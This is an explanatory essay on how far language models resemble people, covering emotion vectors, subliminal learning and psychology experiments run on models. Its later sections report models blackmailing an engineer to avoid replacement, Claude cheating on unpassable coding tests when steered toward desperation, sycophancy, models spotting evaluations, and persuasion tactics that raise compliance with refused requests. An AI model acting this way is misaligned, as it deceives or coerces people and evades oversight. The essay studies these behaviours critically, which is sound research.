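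*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports part of this account. Training on the numbers gradually shifts the student's internal activity in a single direction, closely aligned with the one that represents the trait in the teacher. That direction resembles the persona vectors that researchers use to strengthen or weaken a trait. Training on numbers from a teacher given a neutral instruction causes almost no such shift.

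Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They attribute it to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *W*₀ is one of the network's original tables of numbers, and *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. α sets the size of the change, and *r*, the rank, is the width of the thin tables. If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while *B* and *A* at rank 8 together contain only 64,000. When Nief and colleagues varied the rank, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and weak at the lowest and highest. It disappeared when they trained all the network's numbers.

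The preference also depended heavily on the surrounding text. An ordinary Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9 percent of answers about its favourite animal. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model, the student named it in 50.4 percent of answers when the prompt began with the standard instruction used in training, which states that the model is Qwen. Without that instruction, it did so in only 12.9 percent. A person who had come to love wolves wouldn't lose that preference because someone left out an introduction.

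But LoRA can't be the whole explanation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect in a small base model, Pythia-160M, after ordinary training of the whole network. It also reports transfer between models that didn't share their initial weights, their training text or even their architecture. So the effect may be fragile in chat models but still reflect something more general about how networks learn.

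It is also unclear whether the student acquires a liking for the animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used teachers that favoured the animal. The student may have picked up only the concept of, say, an owl, and then produced it whenever someone asked about animals. Using a teacher that hated owls would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Whatever the student acquires, these experiments weaken one practical claim made for the persona reading, that developers can predict the effects of training by considering what the examples would suggest to a person. A developer could read every number in the list and not foresee that the bookkeeping assistant would develop a preference for wolves.

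### A library that answers back

Others think it is a mistake to look for a mind, alien or human, in a language model. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare language models to print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have accumulated, usually by compressing it. A price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, and people can use it without understanding all the details. A language model similarly summarises writing, and it can also rearrange what it summarises, such as by turning ornate prose into plain language.

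On this reading, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, along with the workers who rated the model's answers. The Assistant is a convenient way of presenting their contributions, as Peter Rabbit is a convenient way of telling children a story. Farrell and colleagues don't think that more data and computing power will turn such a system into an intelligent agent. They say agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their models of it and design new goals.

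This explains the bookkeeping assistant's polite refusal, the claims about blazers and laptops, and the schoolbook explanation of a sum that the network did differently. Farrell and colleagues also use it to predict that models will be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in new ones.

Farrell and colleagues' view explains less about what happens when a model works through a long task. Unlike a library catalogue, a coding assistant can search a company's files for information it needs, use what it finds and change its approach if a test fails. Even if people have written down all of these steps somewhere, as Farrell and colleagues could reply, that wouldn't explain how the system chooses the right one for an unfamiliar set of files. They also emphasise that models depend on human ratings, which fits less well when a program checks the answers and rewards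 the correct ones, since the network can then learn a method that isn't in anyone's writing.

In *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, the philosopher Robert Long raises a more general problem for descriptions of this kind. GPT-2 and GPT-5 both predict tokens, but GPT-2 wrote fluent but chaotic English and GPT-5 is a competent programmer. An explanation that applies equally to both can't account for the difference, and it doesn't rule out other explanations. Money consists of paper, metal and electronic records, but prices still explain what people buy. Similarly, a model could be a cultural technology and also contain something that works like a belief.

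### Cognitive cousins

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, thinks that models and people are alike in mechanism as well as behaviour. On the podcast Mindscape in August 2026, he called them "cognitive cousins". He mentioned another Anthropic result, in which researchers gave a model the first line of a rhyme, about a carrot, and the model chose "rabbit" as the last word of the next line before writing the rest of the line. So a network that produces one token at a time can still plan ahead, as a human poet does.

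His own laboratory adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. They are slower at this because they have to override the habit of reading the word. The researchers told Gemma 2B, a small model with no instruction training, that a crayon was red and had it complete a sentence about the crayon's colour, for which the automatic answer is "red". They then added a rule that swapped red and blue, so the model had to override the automatic answer to follow the rule.

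Sripada says that the automatic answer and the rule act through different pathways in the network. When the team burdened the model with a very long rule, it did worse only when the rule conflicted with the automatic answer, as people would. The study was unpublished at the time of the interview. If the result holds up, it is better evidence than a simple match in behaviour, because the researchers interfered with one process and found the failure that the human theory predicts.

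To explain why such different systems would end up alike, Sripada draws on an idea from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins. Easy problems have many solutions, so a monkey, a person and a network may each solve them differently. Harder and more general problems have fewer good solutions, so systems that can solve them are more likely to resemble each other. This might also explain why Haiku's method of adding looks so odd, since there are many ways to add two small numbers.

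He also argues that human brains and language models both learn by prediction. Long answers this common argument by saying that they predict different things. Brains predict movements, sensations and the state of the body, and evolution shaped what they predict. Long also points out that models learn language first, don't usually have bodies, and can be paused, copied and run in parallel. Pausing and copying matter less than how models learn. An em could also be paused and copied, and it would still be like the person it came from, but unlike a language model it wouldn't have learned about hunger only from sentences.

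Sripada concedes that models need far more words than children do to become fluent, a large difference that he calls an embarrassment for his position. He estimates that a child may need about 100 million words, whereas a model needs 100 to 300 billion, roughly one to three thousand times as many. He argues that two minds can end up with the same contents even if one took much longer to acquire them. He also says that he deliberately argued one side because he expected listeners to know the other.

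Long thinks the most useful evidence will come from the detailed pattern of each system's errors. For example, a model that has learned that A is B often can't say what B is, a failure called the "reversal curse". People make this mistake much less readily, which suggests that models store facts quite differently from people. An invited talk at the NeurIPS conference, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, similarly recommends borrowing methods from researchers who study babies and animals, because they can't assume that a baby's or animal's correct response comes from the same ability an adult would use.

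Sripada's case is mostly about cognition, so he and Yudkowsky could both be largely right. Two accountants may read, remember and plan the same way even though one wants to keep honest books and the other wants to steal. Even if hard problems allow only a few good ways of thinking, that doesn't determine what a system will use its thinking for.

### Whether rewards make models less human-like

Sripada says that prediction gives a model its building blocks and that reinforcement learning assembles them into something useful. More reinforcement learning might therefore change what the model does without making its basic processes less human. But it might instead gradually replace human habits with whatever behavior earns the most reward.

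*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest relevant comparison. It uses transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, to measure how well models predict what each participant did. Models are scored by their loss on the human responses, so a model does well if it gives a high probability to people's actual choices, including their mistakes.

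Base models nearly always predicted people better than post-trained versions of the same models. The difference in Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Both are small, since psychologists usually call even 0.2 a small effect. But the gap for instruction-trained Qwen models grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.04, then 0.13, then 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

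Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' most likely answers matched people's choices less often than base models' did. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Post-training may make models more certain of their answers while people remain unpredictable, but that alone would not make their most likely answers match less often. The researchers suggest that base models capture the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

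This doesn't quite show that heavier reward training is responsible, because post-training also includes examples and Qwen's developers changed other things between generations. The Assistant could also score badly without having become less like a person. A careful accountant's answer to a trick question would be a poor guide to the answers of thousands of volunteers, though she is as human as they are. The training may have made the model more like her and less able to imitate everyone else.

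Further training can also make a model more human-like if its target is human behaviour. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in an earlier collection of experiments. It became better at predicting people even on tasks outside its training data, with an average improvement of 0.28.

Most commercial training has other targets, and some future ones may have no human equivalent. Marks and colleagues give the examples of interpreting data from industrial sensors and running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. They also point out that each new model's training text includes more writing about earlier chatbots, from which it learns how an AI assistant behaves. A later Assistant might then remain a recognisable character but resemble earlier assistants more than it resembles any person.

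## Emotion and self-preservation in tests of AI assistants

A language model could plan and remember much as people do without wanting anything that people want. But assistants often write as if they had human motives. They describe themselves as frustrated or delighted, and in some tests they have threatened people who planned to replace them. They may have learned only how frightened or angry people write, or something inside the network may influence their behavior in some of the ways that fear and anger influence people's.

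### Distress, joy and panic

A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. According to Marks and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes Claude expressing distress when users repeatedly ask for harmful material, and joy when it finishes a difficult technical task such as debugging. They know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage either. Post-training could still have encouraged both indirectly if the people comparing answers tended to prefer the more emotional one.

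Panic is harder to explain this way, because few people would prefer a panicking assistant. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models of that name, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon. In some situations the model wrote as if it were panicking, and its reasoning became visibly worse. For stretches of the game it stopped using its route-finding tool.

Gemini played badly when its language was panicky, and a frightened person can also forget the obvious way out. But Google's researchers noticed this correlation by watching the game, and being in trouble could have caused both the language and the bad play. Gemini also made mistakes that have no obvious connection with emotion. For example, it fixated on finding tea for a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in later remakes of the game.

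A better test would change the panic and keep the game the same. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments of this kind at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Finding emotions in the network

They first had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, on topics such as an eviction notice or a rejected scholarship application. Each story had a character who felt the emotion, but they told the model not to use the emotion's name or close synonyms. The researchers then recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories. They computed a vector for each emotion much like a persona vector, by subtracting the average activity over all the emotions from the average for that one. They also removed patterns that were prominent in unemotional dialogues, since those were probably unrelated to desperation.

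A vector found this way might respond only to emotional vocabulary, so the researchers tested messages that differed by a single digit. In one, a user cheerfully writes that 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol cured their pain and asks for help getting more. When the dose is changed to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector becomes more active, especially just before the reply. The user expresses no fear, so the vector must be responding to what the number means.

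The vectors also differ from each other in roughly the way human emotions do. For 45 emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the two main directions of variation among the vectors with people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. The correlations were 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. The researchers aren't surprised, and suspect that a much simpler program for comparing words would find a similar pattern. A reader could learn from novels alone that grief is closer to sadness than to joy.

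Showing that this knowledge affects what the model does requires steering. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used the choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as chess players have. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the network processed an activity's description raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average. Strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, something rated *D* points above its rival wins with probability

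1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

If the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would therefore choose it about 77 percent of the time after the first change and 15 percent after the second. The increase could mean that the model likes the activity more, or only that the description now seems to refer to something nicer.

### Desperation in a coding task

The effect on programming is harder to dismiss. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, it had to add up a long list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a formula could total them almost instantly. A program that checks the first few numbers and then applies the formula passes the test, but it gives the wrong total for any list whose spacing changes later.

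Without steering, the model used such a trick in 30 percent of attempts. It always did so when the researchers slightly strengthened "desperate", and never when they weakened it by the same amount. Across all seven tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when they greatly weakened "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when they greatly strengthened it.

The transcripts from the runs steered toward desperation showed no clear signs of emotion. So, at least in this task, the representation of desperation did more than make the model write a panicky passage and then continue it in character. Weakening "calm", by contrast, produced capital letters and exclamations as well as more cheating.

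Making a model calmer isn't a complete remedy, because strengthening "calm", "happy" or "loving" made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. Weakening them made it harsher. With "loving" strengthened, it encouraged a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters.

### What the researchers don't claim

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and take no position on whether the model feels anything. They point out that human emotions involve bodily changes, such as a racing heart and shifting hormones, while a model learned about emotion from text. They also found no sign of a lasting mood. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words.

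The researchers looked for lasting moods by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or had no occasion to express it. The classifier did well on similar dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. The network might still have lasting moods in a form the researchers missed. But it may not need them, because it can recover an emotion from earlier text when that emotion becomes relevant.

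The same vectors also represent the emotions of users and fictional characters, as we would expect on the persona reading. High activity in the "desperate" vector doesn't by itself indicate that the Assistant is desperate, since the network may be representing the desperation of a user or character.

Post-training changes how strongly the Assistant's situation activates these vectors. When the models were asked how they felt about Anthropic retiring them, the base model's response denied any strong fear of being shut down. The post-trained model's response described "something unsettling about obsolescence", and its "brooding" vector was much more active. The base model's denial reads like the stock answer of earlier chatbots, which its training text probably included. An assistant's denial of fear is therefore no better evidence of whether it feels fear than an admission would be.

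### Replacing the assistant

The best-known test of self-preservation puts an assistant inside a fictional company. Fortune (2025) describes an early version in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails showing that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions and left it only two real options: accept its replacement or attempt blackmail. In most runs, it chose blackmail.

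In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which included models from other developers. The Decoder reports that in a text-only version of the test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly as often. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

The experimenters also varied the reason for blackmail. In some versions the company's new plans conflicted with the goal in the assistant's instructions, while in others the company only wanted a model that performed better. Many models still chose blackmail without a goal conflict, often on the grounds that they distrusted their replacement.

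A model might behave differently if it detects that the company is fictional. Sofroniew and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a version of the test in steering experiments. The finished Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone, which they attribute to the model being too aware of evaluations, so they had to use an earlier snapshot. A low rate of blackmail can mean that a model is well behaved or that it detected the test.

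### Lessons from chimpanzees

High rates of blackmail in a test don't establish that a model wants to survive. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming by AI models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and take the risks of scheming seriously.

In the best-known anecdote about ape language, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". She seemed to have combined two signs to name something new. But researchers of the period mostly recorded such impressive moments without working out how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that apes could learn language, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive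 sixteen-sign request for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of scheming often rely on anecdotes and lack proper controls and a clear theory of what would count as scheming. The blackmail experimenters acknowledged that their scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show that he would be violent offstage.

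The complaint about anecdotes applies better to a single alarming transcript than to a rate of 96 percent. But a high rate in one contrived situation is weak evidence of how often a model would behave the same way elsewhere. The experimenters would need to vary the situation to see which details mattered.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless version of the test to separate the effect of a conflict from that of a frightening plot. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between them, its wavering over a shutdown command might not be evidence of a wish to survive. This would be a useful control, but it lacks an important feature of blackmail, the harm to the victim, which a good assistant should treat as a decisive reason to refuse.

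Summerfield and colleagues argue that one bad transcript is not enough evidence of scheming, even for people worried about catastrophe. If a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, you can't tell from that one call whether she cheats or made a mistake. They concede that researchers sometimes have good reason to publish before running every control, because AI models improve much faster than chimpanzees do. They would find scheming much less worrying if it turned out to be a kind of instruction following, because people can tell a compliant model what to do.

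Attributing a model's behaviour to its instructions is only reassuring if people can tell which instructions will lead to harm. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls on a test suggesting that the model's self-preservation depended on one line of its instructions, about its ability to continue pursuing its goals. Walls thinks it fairly obvious what the line was hinting at, but still finds the result concerning because many real instructions will be badly written. thezvi doubts that such a line is always necessary, and expects people to give models instructions like it routinely. The Next Web (2026) similarly argues that an AI playing an evil AI is not very far from being one. These arguments are about how dangerous the behaviour is, and don't show that the model had a motive of its own.

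### A story, a fear or a task

Suppose that, in a test, a wholesaler's bookkeeping assistant learns that another model will take over on Friday, and threatens to reveal the manager's secret. The network may be continuing a familiar story in which an AI turns on the people who want to switch it off. It may be in a state that works like fear and makes drastic action more likely. Or it may be protecting its ability to finish the accounts, which it can't do after Friday. These explanations predict different results if researchers change the test.

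| Change | Continuing a story | Fear-like state | Protecting a task | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the AI something other than Claude | More harm, if the character now seems like an AI from fiction | No difference | No difference | Much more harm |
| Remove the conflict between the AI's goal and the company's plans | Little difference | Little difference | Less harm | Many models still chose blackmail |
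| Strengthen "calm" inside the network | Less harm | Less harm | Little difference | Blackmail fell from 22 percent to zero |

The result about names comes from *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who investigated why Claude 4 models had failed these tests. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a related test, in which an AI can sabotage cancer research, with names chosen at random. They conclude that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned about AIs in pre-training. In one experiment, training on documents about good conduct, including stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

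But the name may affect the model's restraint more than its motive. Anthropic had trained Claude to behave well, and that training may have less effect when the model plays an AI with another name. The training would then do less to prevent sabotage, whether the push towards it came from a plot, a fear or a goal.

Steering gives more direct evidence about what causes the model's behavior. In the scenario that Sofroniew and colleagues examined most closely, the snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22 percent of the time. The rate rose to 72 percent when they strengthened "desperate" and to 66 percent when they weakened "calm". It fell to zero when they weakened "desperate" or strengthened "calm".

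"Fear" may be the wrong name for this state, because weakening the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few moral doubts. Strong anger made it reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no secret to bargain with. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions don't all have the same effect. In people, too, nerves can prevent recklessness and rage can ruin a plan.

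The steering results are also compatible with the story explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues derived the vectors from stories, and desperate characters in stories do drastic things. The fear-like state could be part of how the network predicts what its character does next. A familiar plot is probably not the whole explanation, because nobody threatened the AI in the coding tests and desperation still led to cheating.

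Desperation may also be connected to unfinished work. In an ordinary coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget and still had tasks left. On this account, the state is a response to running out of ways to succeed, and a threat of replacement is one possible trigger.

Models that choose blackmail often give their task as the reason. In one transcript from Kutasov and colleagues, the model writes that its main goal is to serve American interests and that being shut down would prevent this. Such reasoning doesn't always reliably show why a model acted as it did. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which hints often changed a model's answers, but the model acknowledged relying on them in its written reasoning only 20 to 30 percent of the time.

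Blackmail without a conflict of goals doesn't rule out the task explanation either, because the model may predict that its replacement will do the job badly. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell the bookkeeping assistant that the accounts are complete and that the firm needs no more bookkeeping from anyone. If the assistant still threatened the manager, it couldn't be trying to protect its work.

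### Newer models

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the replacement test, according to The Next Web. The score is weaker evidence of how Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 behave in other situations, because Anthropic trained both on invented scenarios much like the test, as Kutasov and colleagues explain. In situations far from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's public version of the work, also warns that such training may not carry over to new situations.

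Training on examples of good behaviour alone was surprisingly ineffective. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a similar chance to do harm. The model's average rate of harmful action across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

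Their most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The AI itself was not in danger in these conversations. Training on them reduced harmful action to around 1 percent with one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of invented scenarios needed. Advising people about things like a copyright dispute seems unlikely to remove a fear of being replaced. The training may have left any such fear in place and changed what the Assistant thinks it is right to do about it, as people can be frightened and still behave well.

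The improvement also lasted through further reinforcement learning, at least in a small model whose training environments targeted harmlessness. This is weak evidence that it would last in a model whose developer rewards it heavily for finishing long tasks, where a habit of protecting the task might be useful. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating, and they can't rule out that Opus 4.5 would take harmful action in untested situations. Opus 4.5 also still gives different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself, so the network may not fully identify with the character.

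### An emulation facing deletion

If the wholesaler tells its emulated accountant that it will delete her on Friday, there is much less doubt about where her fear comes from, because the technicians copied it with the rest of her brain. If the emulation is accurate, her simulated heart will beat faster, and she will still be afraid when she turns to an unrelated invoice. Giving her a different name won't change her fear. Whether she really feels it is a separate question, as it is for a model.

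An emulated person's fear of deletion doesn't determine what she will do, since an honest person may accept a loss that she could prevent by blackmail. Her response may also depend on what she counts as death. If another copy of her will keep running, she might think of deletion as losing a few days of memory, as Hanson expects many emulated people to do. But her employer couldn't easily train the fear away, because it could make only limited tweaks to her mind.

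A developer has more control over a model's response to replacement, because the model learned that response from text. Marks and colleagues suggest writing stories about AI characters who are comfortable with being switched off and including those stories in the training data. If this works, a later assistant might have no fear-like response to news of its replacement. Reading the same stories might console the accountant, but she would still have an evolved human brain.

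## Psychology experiments with language models as the subjects

Psychologists have begun running the same experiments on language models that they run on people, to find out how far findings about people apply to models. Many of the results resemble human ones, but a model can produce such results for several reasons.

### Persuading a model to break a rule

The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes seven principles that make people more likely to agree to a request: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (evidence that other people do the same) and unity (a sense of shared identity). In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested whether these principles also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

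The researchers chose two requests that the model is supposed to refuse: to call the user a jerk, and to explain how to synthesise the anaesthetic lidocaine. For each persuasion principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone. In the authority prompt, the user says that Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer, promised that the model would help. In the control, the promise comes from Jim Smith, who knows nothing about AI.

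The team ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and prompt, or 28,000 in all. The model complied in 33 percent of the control conversations and 72 percent of those that used a principle. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase fell to 28 percentage points. They tested no people, but they note that the original effects were about ten times as large as typical effects in social science.

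One explanation, drawn from human psychology, is that each principle appeals to a motive, such as the wish to be consistent. But a model that imitates text would probably behave in much the same way, because people in human writing often agree to what experts ask. Meincke and colleagues suggest this second explanation and add that human raters may have rewarded cooperative answers in post-training. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

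The commitment result is particularly hard to interpret. If the user first asked the model to call them a bozo, it always agreed to call them a jerk afterwards, compared with 19 percent of the time otherwise. But the first exchange also adds an insulting answer to the text the model has to continue, and a predictor might continue that pattern without any wish to be consistent. To test this, researchers could have a different assistant give the first insult. A person who wants to be consistent has no reason to repeat someone else's insult, but a predictor might still continue the pattern.

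The same team has since tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), they asked about six regulated substances, chosen because models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Across 126,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance from 35 to 51 percent. Compliance rose for every principle in every model, although two of the 21 increases weren't statistically significant.

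The researchers attribute the smaller effect partly to the first study's inclusion of an easier request, for an insult. But compliance with the drug request alone had risen by 38 points in GPT-4o mini, so the insult can't explain much of the difference. The newer models may be more resistant. They sometimes noticed the attempt to persuade them, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up". The prompts, substances and scoring also changed between the studies, so it isn't clear how much of the decline is due to the models. The effect of nearly 40 points comes only from GPT-4o mini, which has since been superseded.

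Some of the new controls are tighter. For example, Marie Curie and a stranger are both present in each version of the authority test, and only the person asking the question changes. However, the prompt reads like the opening of a story, and characters in stories tend to answer Marie Curie, so a model imitating stories could show the same effect.

### An essay about Putin

In a standard experiment on attitude change, a researcher asks volunteers to write an essay defending a view they don't hold. Afterwards they often like the view more, especially if they believe they chose to write the essay. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, arguing for something they dislike makes them uncomfortable, and changing their minds relieves the discomfort. If they were ordered to write the essay, the order explains why they did it, so they feel less discomfort.

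Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave GPT-4o a version of this experiment. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about the normal distribution as a control. They then told it to disregard the essay and rely on its broad knowledge when rating Putin on four seven-point scales.

In the first study, of 150 conversations, the ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay. The second study had 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers told the model which side to take in its essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that an essay on one side would be more useful to them. The gap between ratings after favourable and hostile essays was 3.2 (Cohen's *d*) when the researchers dictated the side and 4.2 when the model "chose" it.

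Lehr and colleagues accept that favourable text might make later text more favourable, which could explain the shift without choice, but they argue that this couldn't explain why choice made a difference. The essays weren't noticeably more persuasive when the model chose them, since adjusting for another model's ratings of their quality didn't reduce the effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self.

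But a good predictor of human text should also be sensitive to choice, because a voluntary essay is better evidence of its writer's opinion than one written on orders. Suppose the writer is equally likely to be an admirer or a critic of Putin. After a request for a favourable essay, an admirer who is free to choose writes one with probability 0.9 and a critic with probability 0.5. If the essay is favourable, the probability that the writer is an admirer is

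(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

In this invented example, if both would obey an order equally often, the probability stays at 0.5. A network that predicts such a writer's ratings will therefore rate Putin higher after a voluntary essay, without any discomfort. This resembles Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, a rival account of human attitude change in which people infer their attitudes from their own actions. So the experiment is evidence against the idea that only the essay's tone matters, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from a sense of self or from an inference about a character.

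Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study but had the user supply the essay in some conversations. The model's ratings still moved in the essay's direction, so the shift doesn't require the model to have written anything. However, they didn't repeat the comparison between choosing and obeying, which was the main evidence for a sense of self. An experiment that varied both choice and authorship would be more informative. If a user's free choice to praise Putin raised the model's ratings as much as the model's own choice did, a sense of self would be a poor explanation.

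The attitude change may also depend on the model and the procedure. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) put simulated people run by Google's Gemma 2 through three other classic experiments. In one, participants spend half an hour turning pegs and then tell the next volunteer that it was fun. Simulated people without a special script showed no attitude change in any of the three experiments.

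The characters did show the effect when the researchers scripted their reasoning according to a theory, for example by having them look for conflicts among their beliefs and resolve them. But this took a good deal of manual adjustment. For instance, the researchers had to stop sending every character to the same café before the experiment, because the visit clashed with some characters' personalities and produced dissonance of its own. Since the researchers adjusted the simulations until they reproduced known results, the simulations' success isn't evidence that the theories transfer to models. The choice effect that Lehr and colleagues reported comes only from GPT-4o, which has also been superseded.

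### Flattering answers on a personality test

People tend to present themselves favourably in surveys, which psychologists call social desirability bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) explains that some psychologists measure it with statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Few people could honestly agree with many such statements.

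Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested a wide range of models for the same bias. They used a standard 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits and varied how many questions the models received, since a long list is easier to recognise as a personality test than a single question. When the models could infer that their personality was being evaluated, their scores moved towards the desirable ends of the scales, such as higher extraversion and lower neuroticism.

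A person who gave flattering answers on a personality test would presumably want to make a good impression. A predictor would do it because people do, or because post-training had made the Assistant agreeable and the questionnaire brought this out. The format may also contribute, because when a model answers many questions in one conversation, each flattering answer becomes part of the text and makes another one more likely. Varying the number of questions doesn't by itself separate this from an effect of recognising the test, but telling a model that one isolated question belongs to a personality test would.

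The bias matters when using questionnaires to find out what a model is like. *The Personality Trap* (2026) warns that scores may partly measure self-presentation instead of stable traits. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models avoid endorsing less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly, but reveal them when prompted indirectly.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) offers one remedy, a test built from 30 pairs of statements about different traits, matched as closely as possible for how desirable they sound. A model has to favour one statement over the other, so it can't make itself look better by agreeing with both. This helps to measure traits, but it doesn't explain why models give flattering answers about themselves in ordinary tests. The models that Salecha and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier,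 and current ones may not shift as much.

### Experiments the model has read about

Recall is most likely to explain a match between a language model's answers and people's when the experiment is famous. In Solomon Asch's test of conformity, participants judge the length of a line after several actors all give the same wrong answer. Participants go along with the actors about a third of the time.

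Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate recall from a real tendency to conform, and did the same for other well-known effects. The study used two controls. Prompts either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and they used either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure, such as strings of symbols in place of lines. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. Zero means no effect.

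| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming to a wrong majority | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Anchoring on a suggested number | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Choosing differently when gains become losses | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Continuing because of money already spent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

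The model conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. It often stated the right answer but then followed the group, like a volunteer who has worked out what the researcher wants. Two Llama models almost never conformed, even when the prompt named the experiment.

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to move towards a suggested number. The model ignored the number when it knew the answer and adopted it almost exactly when asked about something invented. Bose points out that adopting the number may be reasonable in the second case, since no other information was available. People usually give estimates between these extremes, because they have partial knowledge and rely partly on the suggestion.

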